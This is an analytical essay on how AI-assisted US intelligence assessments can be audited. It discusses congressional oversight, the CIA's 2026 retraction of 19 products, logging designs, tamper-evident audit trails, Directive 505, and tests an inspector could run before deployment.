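Zulauf's *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* explains that the 2004 law creating the post of Director of National Intelligence requires the director to appoint someone who can counsel analysts and open inquiries into poor tradecraft, bias or politicization. Zulauf used to be that appointee. An agency's director can also order a review, as John Ratcliffe did with the Russia assessment. Both routes depend on officials inside the executive branch.

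Congress is outside the executive branch, but it can't always get the information it requests. In December 2025 it passed legislation requiring a classified report on the Director's Initiatives Group, a task force set up by Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, whose stated aim was to root out politicization. Gabbard's office missed the January deadline, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026), though a spokesperson said it would still provide the information.

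Oversight depends on political interest as much as legal power. The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* reports that the Republican-run Congress gave the agencies little scrutiny in the first two years of President Trump's second term. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who takes over the House intelligence committee in January 2027, plans to investigate firings and whether analysts censored themselves, which the committee could have done before the election.

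### Deeks's double black box

In *The Double Black Box*, published in Just Security, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes one black box inside another. The inner box is the AI model, whose internal processes even its programmers generally can't follow. The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions, which keeps outsiders from checking them. As a result, overseers can't see how officials use the model, and the officials can't fully explain its advice.

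Deeks looks first to the traditional overseers: Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. Each has weaknesses. Congressional committees, for example, have few staff and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. Deeks therefore adds foreign allies, state and local governments, and American technology companies. These groups often know something about the government's tools and have something the government needs, which gives them leverage. An ally could ask how a model handles its reports before agreeing to share them.

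Most proposed remedies would strengthen Congress. Deeks suggests a statute on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the law for covert action, with regular reports to Congress and a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. An interagency process within the executive branch would review high-risk tools. According to Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, the book on which the article is based also proposes an expert oversight board.

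Patel supports much of this but doubts that the notification rules would fit AI. Laws on covert action and military force assume separate events that an official can report, while an AI system may run in the background all day. Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions it wants to hear about, and its members might lack the expertise to judge what they received. Patel also doubts that companies will restrain agencies they are urging to adopt more AI. Deeks acknowledges that companies may misdescribe their systems or refuse to share data.

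A congressional committee could learn from a yearly inventory that the agency has a drafting tool, but not that the tool wrote "likely" in the missile draft. Deeks warns that Congress may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key report, and so may not know what to investigate.

A log makes it possible to rerun an analysis and test the effect of removing a source, but it reveals only a little about how the model reached its conclusion because it doesn't contain the model's reasons. Nor does keeping a log give outsiders access, since the agency stores it in a classified system and decides who may read it. Logs are therefore most useful to overseers the agency has already let in. The Senate staff who examined the Iraq estimate had to interview people to learn who had known what. They could have looked up some of the answers in a good log if the agency had agreed to hand it over.

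### Opacity that somebody chooses

When an agency calls its analysis opaque, an overseer should ask whether an order could make it less so. An order can't make a model's weights readable, but Congress or a court may be able to order the agency to produce the prompts. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call an intentional lack of transparency "deliberate opacity" and argue that people often overstate the importance of technical opacity, which comes from the model itself.

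They start from the fact that an official who uses an algorithm acts for the public but also has private interests, such as avoiding blame. Secrecy can serve the public's interests or the official's own. They conclude that overseers shouldn't accept an official's reasons for secrecy at face value, and examine three common reasons.

Companies often say that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The main economic argument for such secrecy is that it lets inventors recover their investment before competitors copy them. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this argument doesn't apply to an agency that builds its own system with public money, and applies only weakly to a company that builds one to order, because the contract price can cover the cost of innovation. The argument is stronger for a company that sells a ready-made product, as a general-purpose language model usually is, but it justifies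 withholding details only from competitors, not from a cleared inspector.

Officials also say that people would use the information to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that gaming is a serious risk only if the system relies on imperfect signs of what it is trying to measure and people can easily change those signs without changing the underlying facts. They have loan and job applicants in mind, but the conditions fit a hostile state fairly well. If it learned that the American model gives weight to fuel trucks, it could send trucks to every base. The agency therefore has good reason not to publish what the model relies on, but Cofone and Strandburg note that an organization can avoid this risk by giving such details only to an auditor.

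Cofone and Strandburg reject the remaining excuse, that nobody can understand the algorithm. They argue that the organization chose it, that a more explainable one often performs almost as well, and that the owners of even an opaque system can describe its training data and objectives. The point about performance is less convincing for systems that draft assessments. A simple formula may rate loan applicants about as well as a complex model, but no readable set of rules can write an assessment from 40 reports.

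They propose first disclosing error rates, which reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to game the system. A suspicious pattern would oblige the organization to explain itself or disclose more. An agency could tell its congressional committee how often events described as "likely" actually happened, with separate figures for AI-assisted drafts and drafts by people. That would reveal no sources, though collecting enough clear outcomes could take years.

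### The CIA's retraction of 19 products

On February 20, 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 of the agency's products. The CIA (2026) said the products fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had identified the 19 after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. An internal review under Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, agreed with the board.

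The CIA released redacted versions of three of the retracted reports, on women in violent white extremist movements (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020). Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, noted that they came from the Biden, Obama and first Trump administrations respectively. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said he had been sending back reports of this kind for years because they contained no intelligence.

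According to IANS's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*, a senior official said two of the reports relied on open-source material from groups such as Planned Parenthood and the Human Rights Campaign. An auditor can properly question the use of those sources, because analysts are supposed to describe their sources' motives and possible bias. But the official also called the 2021 report an example of how analysts should not spend their time, which is an objection to its subject rather than its tradecraft.

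Critics argue that the review was itself political. Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that intelligence professionals should make such judgments and that political appointees appeared to be dictating which analysis was acceptable (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Stabile points out in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026) that the board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings on Russia, and Katie Miller, a former official in the second Trump administration.

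Stabile also defends the 2021 report, which discussed two groups named in the first Trump administration's own counterterrorism strategy and said that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 Dallas Humber, a woman who had done such work for an extremist network, received a 30-year prison sentence. This suggests the subject was worth studying, but a judgment can turn out right even if its sourcing was poor.

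Brian O'Neill, a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, gives more direct evidence on tradecraft. In *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, he says the three reports make clear judgments, cite their reporting and don't recommend policy. He accepts that agencies should review their own work but thinks they should do it internally, not as a public event.

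Outsiders can't fully settle the dispute. The CIA didn't say in its announcement which standard each product broke, and 16 of the 19 remain secret. The size of the review is another reason for caution, because reviewers who wrongly failed only 5% of sound reports would still fail 20 out of 400. Ellis's review doesn't remove this problem if it started from the board's list, since reviewers who know that others have failed a report may look for reasons to agree. The three released reports span three presidencies, which counts against simple partisanship, but they all cover subjects that the current administration dislikes. To test for bias against those subjects, an auditor would need to know how the board treated equally well-sourced reports on other subjects.

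With detailed logs, an honest reviewer could have checked whether the 2021 report left out contrary evidence that its author had found. But a partisan reviewer could have used the same logs to search every analyst's prompts for words such as "gender" and list the analysts who had used them.

### When analysts know that others may read the log

Officials have already used internal messages against intelligence staff. Government Executive (2025) reported that Gabbard said she had fired more than 100 officers from 15 agencies after National Security Agency employees' chats about sexual themes and gender transition surgery became public. The firings were over personal conversations on a work system, not analysis.

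A later effort reportedly went further, seeking e-mails and chat logs from several agencies. Marcus, in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*, retells a Washington Post report that the Director's Initiatives Group made the request and allegedly wanted to use AI to search the messages for employees who opposed the president's agenda. The effort had not succeeded, and a spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the report. Members of Congress asked the inspector general about it, and Rep. Lofgren's office warned of "political screening" in a statement. Sources also told the Post that such a collection would be a valuable target for foreign spies. A central store of every analyst's prompts and doubts would carry the same risk.

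Analysts can respond to such risks by tailoring what they write to whoever might read the log. They might ask the model for "the best case against a move" because the request looks careful, then ignore the answer. They might also stop typing their doubts and discuss them in person instead. The officers who distrusted Curveball softened their criticism when they put it in writing, even without automatic logging.

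There is evidence that analysts feel under pressure. Himes told Reuters that a survey required by law showed the workforce beginning to feel "very real political pressure" in 2025. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that a significantly larger number of CIA employees now tell the agency's ombudsman they worry about political influence on analysis. The survey was voluntary, and the number of responses is unknown. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that officers are learning from firings and revoked clearances to stay silent. This evidence concerns punishment for unwelcome conclusions and doesn't isolate the effect of logging, so the claim that more detailed logs make analysts less candid is plausible but untested.

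If it is true, it will also make the remaining logs harder to interpret. Suppose analysts have serious doubts about 50 of every 100 judgments. If they record nine in ten of those doubts, 55 logs contain no doubt, and 5 of those logs (9%) are missing one. If they record only one in ten, 95 logs contain no doubt and 45 of those (47%) are missing one, so an auditor learns almost nothing from the absence of a recorded doubt.

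### Why agencies should record anyway

Keeping fewer records would hinder honest auditors more than partisan ones. To judge whether an assessment was sound, an auditor needs most of the record, including the searches, rejected reports and drafts. Someone who wants a scandal can create one from a few embarrassing sentences in ordinary e-mail, even if the agency logs nothing else.

Records can also clear people. According to Michigan Public, Gabbard's office published internal e-mails and memos in July 2025 and said they showed that Obama officials had "manufactured and politicized intelligence" about Russia. Reuters reported that several earlier inquiries contradict that claim, including the CIA's 2025 tradecraft review. The CIA's reviewers could check what had happened because the e-mails, drafts and dates had survived.

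Much of a pipeline's log contains little about anyone's opinions. Document identifiers, search results, model versions and seeds show which sources the software used and let an auditor repeat its steps. An agency could keep these records for years and set stricter rules for analysts' notes and prompts, such as requiring a written reason before anyone opens them and logging each reader's name. These rules wouldn't stop a determined director from reading the notes and prompts, but a later inspector could see who had opened them and what reason they had given.

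The retraction also shows how secrecy hurts the analysts concerned. O'Neill and Stabile could defend the three released reports because they could read them, but no outsider can cite the text of the other 16 to defend the analysts who wrote them.

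## Choosing a design that can be audited

An agency largely settles what a later auditor can find out before anyone starts writing, when it chooses how to produce its assessments. Suppose it is considering four designs for the missile assessment:

- **Analyst alone:** a person searches, reads and writes without AI.
- **Unsaved chat:** the analyst also consults a chat assistant, and nobody keeps the sessions.
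- **Logged pipeline:** software searches, translates and summarizes in separate steps, and the analyst enters each judgment into the same log.
- **Agent:** an AI system searches, reasons and drafts by itself, the agency logs everything it reads and writes, and a manager approves the result.

### The five audit questions applied to each design

| Audit question | Analyst alone | Unsaved chat | Logged pipeline | Agent |
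|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sources were available and used? | Cited reports, perhaps the search | Cited reports, but not what went into the chat | Every report found or excluded | Every document opened, scattered over many searches |
| Do they support the claims? | Checkable by hand or software | Checkable, except for claims taken from the chat | Checkable at every step | Checkable, but with no fixed steps to follow |
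| Can someone repeat the steps? | Only the search | Only the search | The software's steps, but not the analyst's | All of them, with varying results |
| What moved the judgment? | The analyst's memory | A memory that may miss the chat's influence | Reasons entered at the time | Source-removal tests on the judgment itself |
| Who decided and approved? | Named people, if drafts survive | Named people, but not whether a model chose the words | A name and time for each judgment | A named approver, but no human author |

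An analyst working alone leaves endnotes for the 12 cited reports, but the auditor can reconstruct the search that narrowed 2,000 reports to 40 only if the search system recorded it. If the analyst used a chat and didn't save it, the auditor can't tell from the finished text whether the analyst pasted in five reports or the model answered a question from its training. The pipeline stores the identifier and rank of every report, including the 1,960 it excluded. An agent might run 30 searches and open a few results from each, so the auditor has to combine 30 lists to learn which reports it didn't open.

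Under every design, an auditor can compare the cited reports with the sentences that cite them. Uncited claims are harder to trace. An analyst working alone can often say where one came from, but an analyst who took it from a chat may not know where the model got it. The pipeline saves every summary made between the report and the draft, so the auditor can see where "ready to load" became "have loaded". The agent also keeps notes, but it decides when to write them and what to include, and the auditor first has to work out the order of events.

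Nobody can repeat an analyst's reading and thinking, and if a chat wasn't saved, nobody can even reconstruct the prompts. If the agency has stored the right versions, it can rerun the pipeline's software one step at a time, up to the point where the analyst takes over. It can also rerun the agent from start to finish, but the agent may take different steps each time.

The agent's one clear advantage is that the auditor can run a source-removal test on the judgment itself. In the pipeline, the same test shows only how the officer's reports affected the rankings and summaries that the analyst saw. To audit the analyst's judgment, the auditor has to rely on the reasons the analyst entered. Those are better evidence than an interview months later, and much better than an interview with someone who can't say whether a chat assistant suggested the word "likely".

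In the designs without a log, an analyst and a manager sign the assessment, but an auditor can learn who changed "roughly even chance" to "likely" only if drafts or e-mails survive. If the analyst consulted a model in a chat that wasn't saved, even the drafts won't show whether a person or the model proposed the change. The pipeline attaches a name and time to each judgment. The agent's log records which manager approved the draft, but no person made the hundreds of small choices that led to it.

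The unsaved chat is the worst design for auditing because it leaves no record of how the model influenced the work. It is also the easiest to adopt by accident, since an analyst needs only a browser tab. The pipeline is the best design for auditing sources, support and approval, and the agent is the best for running experiments. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes future teams of people and AI systems that analyze data in real time and learn continuously. If that learning changes the models themselves, the agency will need to store a new version after every change.

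### Separate steps or one model

Researchers who study interviews face a similar choice. They can upload all their transcripts to a chatbot and ask for the main themes, but this leaves no record of which passages the model used. Or they can have a model process one piece of text at a time. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet tool that does this, with one piece of text per row, and saves the prompt, input and output for each.

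In one case study, the tool processed 23 interview transcripts twice. The two runs agreed perfectly on whether each of three topics came up in a transcript. But the model counted 43 or 44 mentions of research ethics boards, while the original human coding listed 33. Lu and colleagues did not establish which count was right. The tool had saved a quotation for each mention, so a researcher could read the extra ones and decide.

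However, a model that reads each report separately can't combine them. In the missile example, it could not notice that three of the 40 reports contain the same officer's story. The pipeline therefore needs another step that compares the reports, and that step will be harder to audit than the others.

Dividing analysis into separate steps may also lose distinctions. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) used a small language model to interpret Danish interviews and ordinary code to keep the links between passages, labels and themes. The model's labels covered roughly the same ground as those of human coders, and experts rated its justifications highly, but the model produced fewer and broader themes. In an intelligence pipeline, a model with the same tendency could merge "routine exercise" and "bluff" into "no move",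 and the assessment would lose one of the alternatives called for in Directive 203. Jeldtoft and Yousef keep labels that fit no theme in a separate pool, and an agency could do the same with reports that fit none of its explanations.

### Recording what the pipeline rejects

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) gives some idea of what a full record of rejected material would look like. It describes a search system for financial documents that logs the candidates it considers, with the reason for accepting or rejecting each one. In a test on 145 questions about company filings, answers based on this system cited the correct sources more often than answers based on an ordinary keyword search, scoring 0.515 against 0.463 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers were no more accurate, so the case for such a log rests on its use in auditing. A small model, marked strictly, got 11.0% of the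 questions right with the new system and 11.7% with the keyword search.

The log contained 103,497 rejections, or about 714 per question. About 93% of them concerned the wrong company, which left about 47 per question that a reviewer might want to read. Most of the 1,960 excluded missile reports would be just as uninteresting, so the log should group them by reason. The main constraint is the time it takes to read the log, since 2,000 identifiers, scores and reasons take up less space than a photograph.

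Lunyakin's system counted the documents that passed every test but missed the final cut, but it didn't record which documents they were. In the missile example, an auditor couldn't identify the report ranked forty-first, which is probably the excluded report they would most want to see.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) offers a framework for deciding how much to record. It borrows from English administrative law, in which courts review the whole process behind an official's decision. The framework recommends recording both the technical and the human steps, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects, and choosing records to suit the people who will review them. Staff may record too little because they don't realize that a meeting or a purchasing decision will matter later, while too many records can overwhelm a reviewer. A partial record may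 also mislead investigators about the source of a fault. If an agency logs what its software does but not what its managers do, for example, investigators will tend to blame the software. Cobbe and colleagues argue for the framework from legal principles, so it is not yet clear how well it would guide an intelligence agency.

### A readable formula or a learned score

Lunyakin's system also shows what a readable score looks like. It ranks documents with a fixed formula, which in terms of the missile search would be roughly:

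score = 0.45 × matching words + 0.20 × links to the subject + 0.20 × matching topics + 0.15 × matching dates

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the report ranked fortieth scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 on the four parts, for a total of 0.65. The report ranked forty-first scores 0.4, 0.5, 1 and 1, for a total of 0.63. The auditor can see that the second report fits the topic and dates better but ranked lower because its wording differs from the query's, perhaps "launchers" instead of "missiles".

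A learned score might have rated the two words as close in meaning, but the auditor would have to discover that by rewording the report and running the search again. Lunyakin's results don't show which kind of score finds more of the relevant reports, because none of the systems compared used a learned score for the search. An agency would have to test both on files where people have already marked the relevant reports.

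The agency could also use both, keep any report that either ranks in its top 40, and log which one ranked it there. The analyst would then have at most 80 reports to read instead of 40. The agency has no such choice for translation and summary, since no short formula can do either.

A readable formula still needs an explanation. The log should record who decided that matching words should count for 0.45 of the score, and why.

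### Keeping old models

Rerunning an old draft requires the model that wrote it, and storing old models is inexpensive. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so sixty monthly versions would fit on one large hard disk, at 8.4 terabytes. But the agency also has to keep compatible chips and software, and a vendor may refuse to hand over the weights at any price.

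If it refuses, the agency can run the most important tests before the model disappears. When it publishes a major assessment, it could rerun the analysis with each main source removed in turn and store the results. That would take a few hundred runs per source. A later auditor couldn't test new ideas but would know whether the judgment depended on the army officer, provided that someone had grouped his reports.

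### Logs that reveal tampering

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, designed a log that covers both software and the people in charge of it. Small programs add a time-stamped entry whenever someone trains, tests, installs, changes or uses a model. Managers add their own entries for approvals and for waivers of the usual rules, with a name, a reason and any conditions. Each entry contains a hash of the one before. An organization can also set rules, such as requiring an approval in the log before a model goes into service.

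Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their design with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could learn from the log which version was running, what instructions it had and who had approved it. It would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues say that a trail records the order of events but doesn't explain their causes. They built a small working version to show that the design is practical, but did not test it with auditors.

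To protect privacy, the working version stores a hash of each request and response, with at most a short preview. An intelligence agency would need to keep the full texts as well, in a more restricted store, because an auditor can't recover a deleted text from its hash. The agency would also need to send hashes to an outsider, partly because if someone deletes the last 20 entries in the chain, the remaining ones still fit together.

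Hashing takes almost no computing time, but it is inconvenient because every correction, even of a typing error, has to be a new entry.

### Making the record the product

A July 2026 article by practitioners in The Cipher Brief proposes making the recorded process the main product, which goes much further than keeping a log beside the assessment. As analysts work, they would enter the reliability of each source, the credibility of its information, how much weight that information deserves and how it bears on other events. Software would attach these entries to a lasting subject, such as a particular missile base, along with the source, the action that brought the item to the analyst's attention and every decision an analyst made about it.

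Decision-makers could ask a chat system about the current analysis instead of waiting for a publication date, and the system would adapt its answers to each reader's concerns. The practitioners compare this arrangement to a trading desk, where analysts adjust their positions all day.

Analysts could add new judgments but never revise old ones, which makes it possible to score their judgments fairly. One method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the missiles stay put, an analyst who gave a 70% chance that they would move scores 0.49, and one who said 40% scores 0.16. Without a record from the time, the first analyst might sincerely remember having said something closer to 40%.

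Entering judgments would take an analyst 80 minutes if each of 40 reports needed four values and each value took 30 seconds. Analysts already skip structured techniques that take less effort, so an agency would have to make the entries part of the job and accept that analysts would produce fewer assessments.

The practitioners leave judgment to people because they distrust a model's account of its own reasoning, but an analyst's entries are also an account of the analyst's own reasoning. Like the stockbrokers in the 1972 experiment, an analyst could sincerely give the officer a low weight and still be swayed by his story. With a few hundred judgments from the same analyst, an agency could at least use the proposed record to compare the weights the analyst entered with the weights those judgments imply.

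The software also influences the judgment, although the analyst makes it. In this design, the software sorts the incoming material and flags what seems important, and the analyst accepts, challenges or adds to what it found. If it never flags a report that contradicts the officer, the record will contain no judgment about that report. The agency can reduce this problem by logging what the software did not flag and having analysts read a random sample of it.

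The practitioners say the structure lets an agency trace a wrong judgment to a particular weight or relationship, but the agency can't do this from one event. If the missile judgment rests on 12 weights, changing any of several might have produced a better answer. The agency would need many cases in which the same source or relationship recurs. A company that assesses shipping risks may have them, but an agency watching one country's missiles probably won't.

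Finally, the chat system makes it harder to know what a decision-maker was told. It might describe a 60% chance as "likely" to the president and as "a real possibility" to a general. The article doesn't mention storing these answers. Unless the agency keeps every one, an auditor could have a complete record of the analysis without the assessment the president read.

An agency that likes this design could gain some of the agent's advantage by having a model write its own judgment from the same file. The software could keep that judgment sealed until the analyst had entered theirs. The auditor could then rerun the model without the officer's reports. This would show how much the model's judgment depended on those reports, though the analyst may have read the file differently.

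### What Directive 505 requires

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of Directive 505, says that an American intelligence agency's AI "shall be auditable" for performance and for compliance with the relevant guidance. Each agency has to audit its AI periodically, and its staff must be able to review and verify the results. Agencies must also maintain traceability between a system's input data and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

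Agencies also have to list their models in a central registry. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject what the AI produces. Readers should learn when AI has produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive, unless security prevents it. Where relevant, agencies have to design their systems so that analysts can follow Directives 203 and 206.

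The directive still appears to be in force, though probably not for long in its present form. The Director of National Intelligence signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. A later technical amendment brought it into line with the new president's orders, mainly on diversity programs, but kept the audit provisions. ODNI's list of directives still included it in July 2026.

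But its section on risk relies on a Biden administration national security memorandum that President Trump replaced on June 5, 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The new memorandum also orders agencies to update their rules on oversight, testing and risk, according to CADE Project's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* (2026). Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that ODNI was already working on a new AI framework in March. The sentences on auditing and traceability don't cite the old memorandum, so its replacement doesn't directly undermine them, but a new framework could easily change them.

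Even at full strength, the directive leaves most of the design open. It doesn't define "auditable" or specify which records an agency must keep and for how long. "Periodically" could mean every month or every five years. The directive doesn't require anyone to preserve old models or specify who decides what is practicable. It also concerns audits of AI systems by the agencies that use them. An agency's drafting tool could pass every annual test, and the agency could still be unable to reconstruct the missile assessment for an outside inspector.

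The directive also exempts AI tools that are free to the public from almost all of its provisions, provided that the agency uses them unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about published news reports may therefore be using the design with the worst record of the four, exempt from the rule that AI must be auditable.

### Tests to run before deployment

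An inspector can define "auditable" concretely by testing the system on a practice file with invented reports and faults known only to the inspector.

| What the inspector does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Picks 59 sourced claims at random from practice drafts and asks staff who didn't write them to find the original reports | They succeed every time |
| Names a relevant report that the search left out | Staff can show its score and why it missed the cut |
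| Reruns a month-old draft after new reports have arrived | The search returns the original 40 reports, and "likely" appears about as often as before |
| Declares one source a fabricator | The system lists every claim that depends on him, including those that reached the draft through a summary |
| Plants three reports from one person without a shared identifier | The draft doesn't treat them as independent confirmation |
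| Changes one log entry, deletes another and cuts off the last 20 | The checks detect all three |
| Switches off logging during one step | The pipeline stops, or marks the draft as incomplete |
| Changes an analyst's judgment after approval | The log keeps the original and records who changed it, and when |

The test uses 59 claims because, if 5% of all claims had a broken trail, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An inspector who sees 59 successes can therefore be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Ten successes would be weak evidence, because a system with a 5% failure rate would pass ten checks about 60% of the time.

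The shared-source test is the one a well-built system is most likely to fail. If nothing in the three reports connects them, the inspector should accept a draft that marks their independence as unknown.

These tests show whether the records exist and work, but the agency also needs to know whether the records help auditors find more mistakes. Lu and colleagues warn that a tool can produce a complete trail that no researcher reads, and none of the published systems described above came with such a test. An inspector could run one by giving two groups of auditors the same faulty assessments. One group would get the logs, and the other only the finished text, the cited reports and an interview with the author.

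Suppose the drafts contain 20 planted faults, and auditors with logs find 15 while those without logs find 9. The difference is 30 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 29, so the result would barely rule out chance. With 80 faults, the margin falls to about 14 points. The inspector should also record the hours each group spent, since logs that take three times as long to read may not be worth having for routine assessments. The agency should repeat the tests whenever it replaces a model or changes a step, because an audit trail that worked with the old software may not work with the new.
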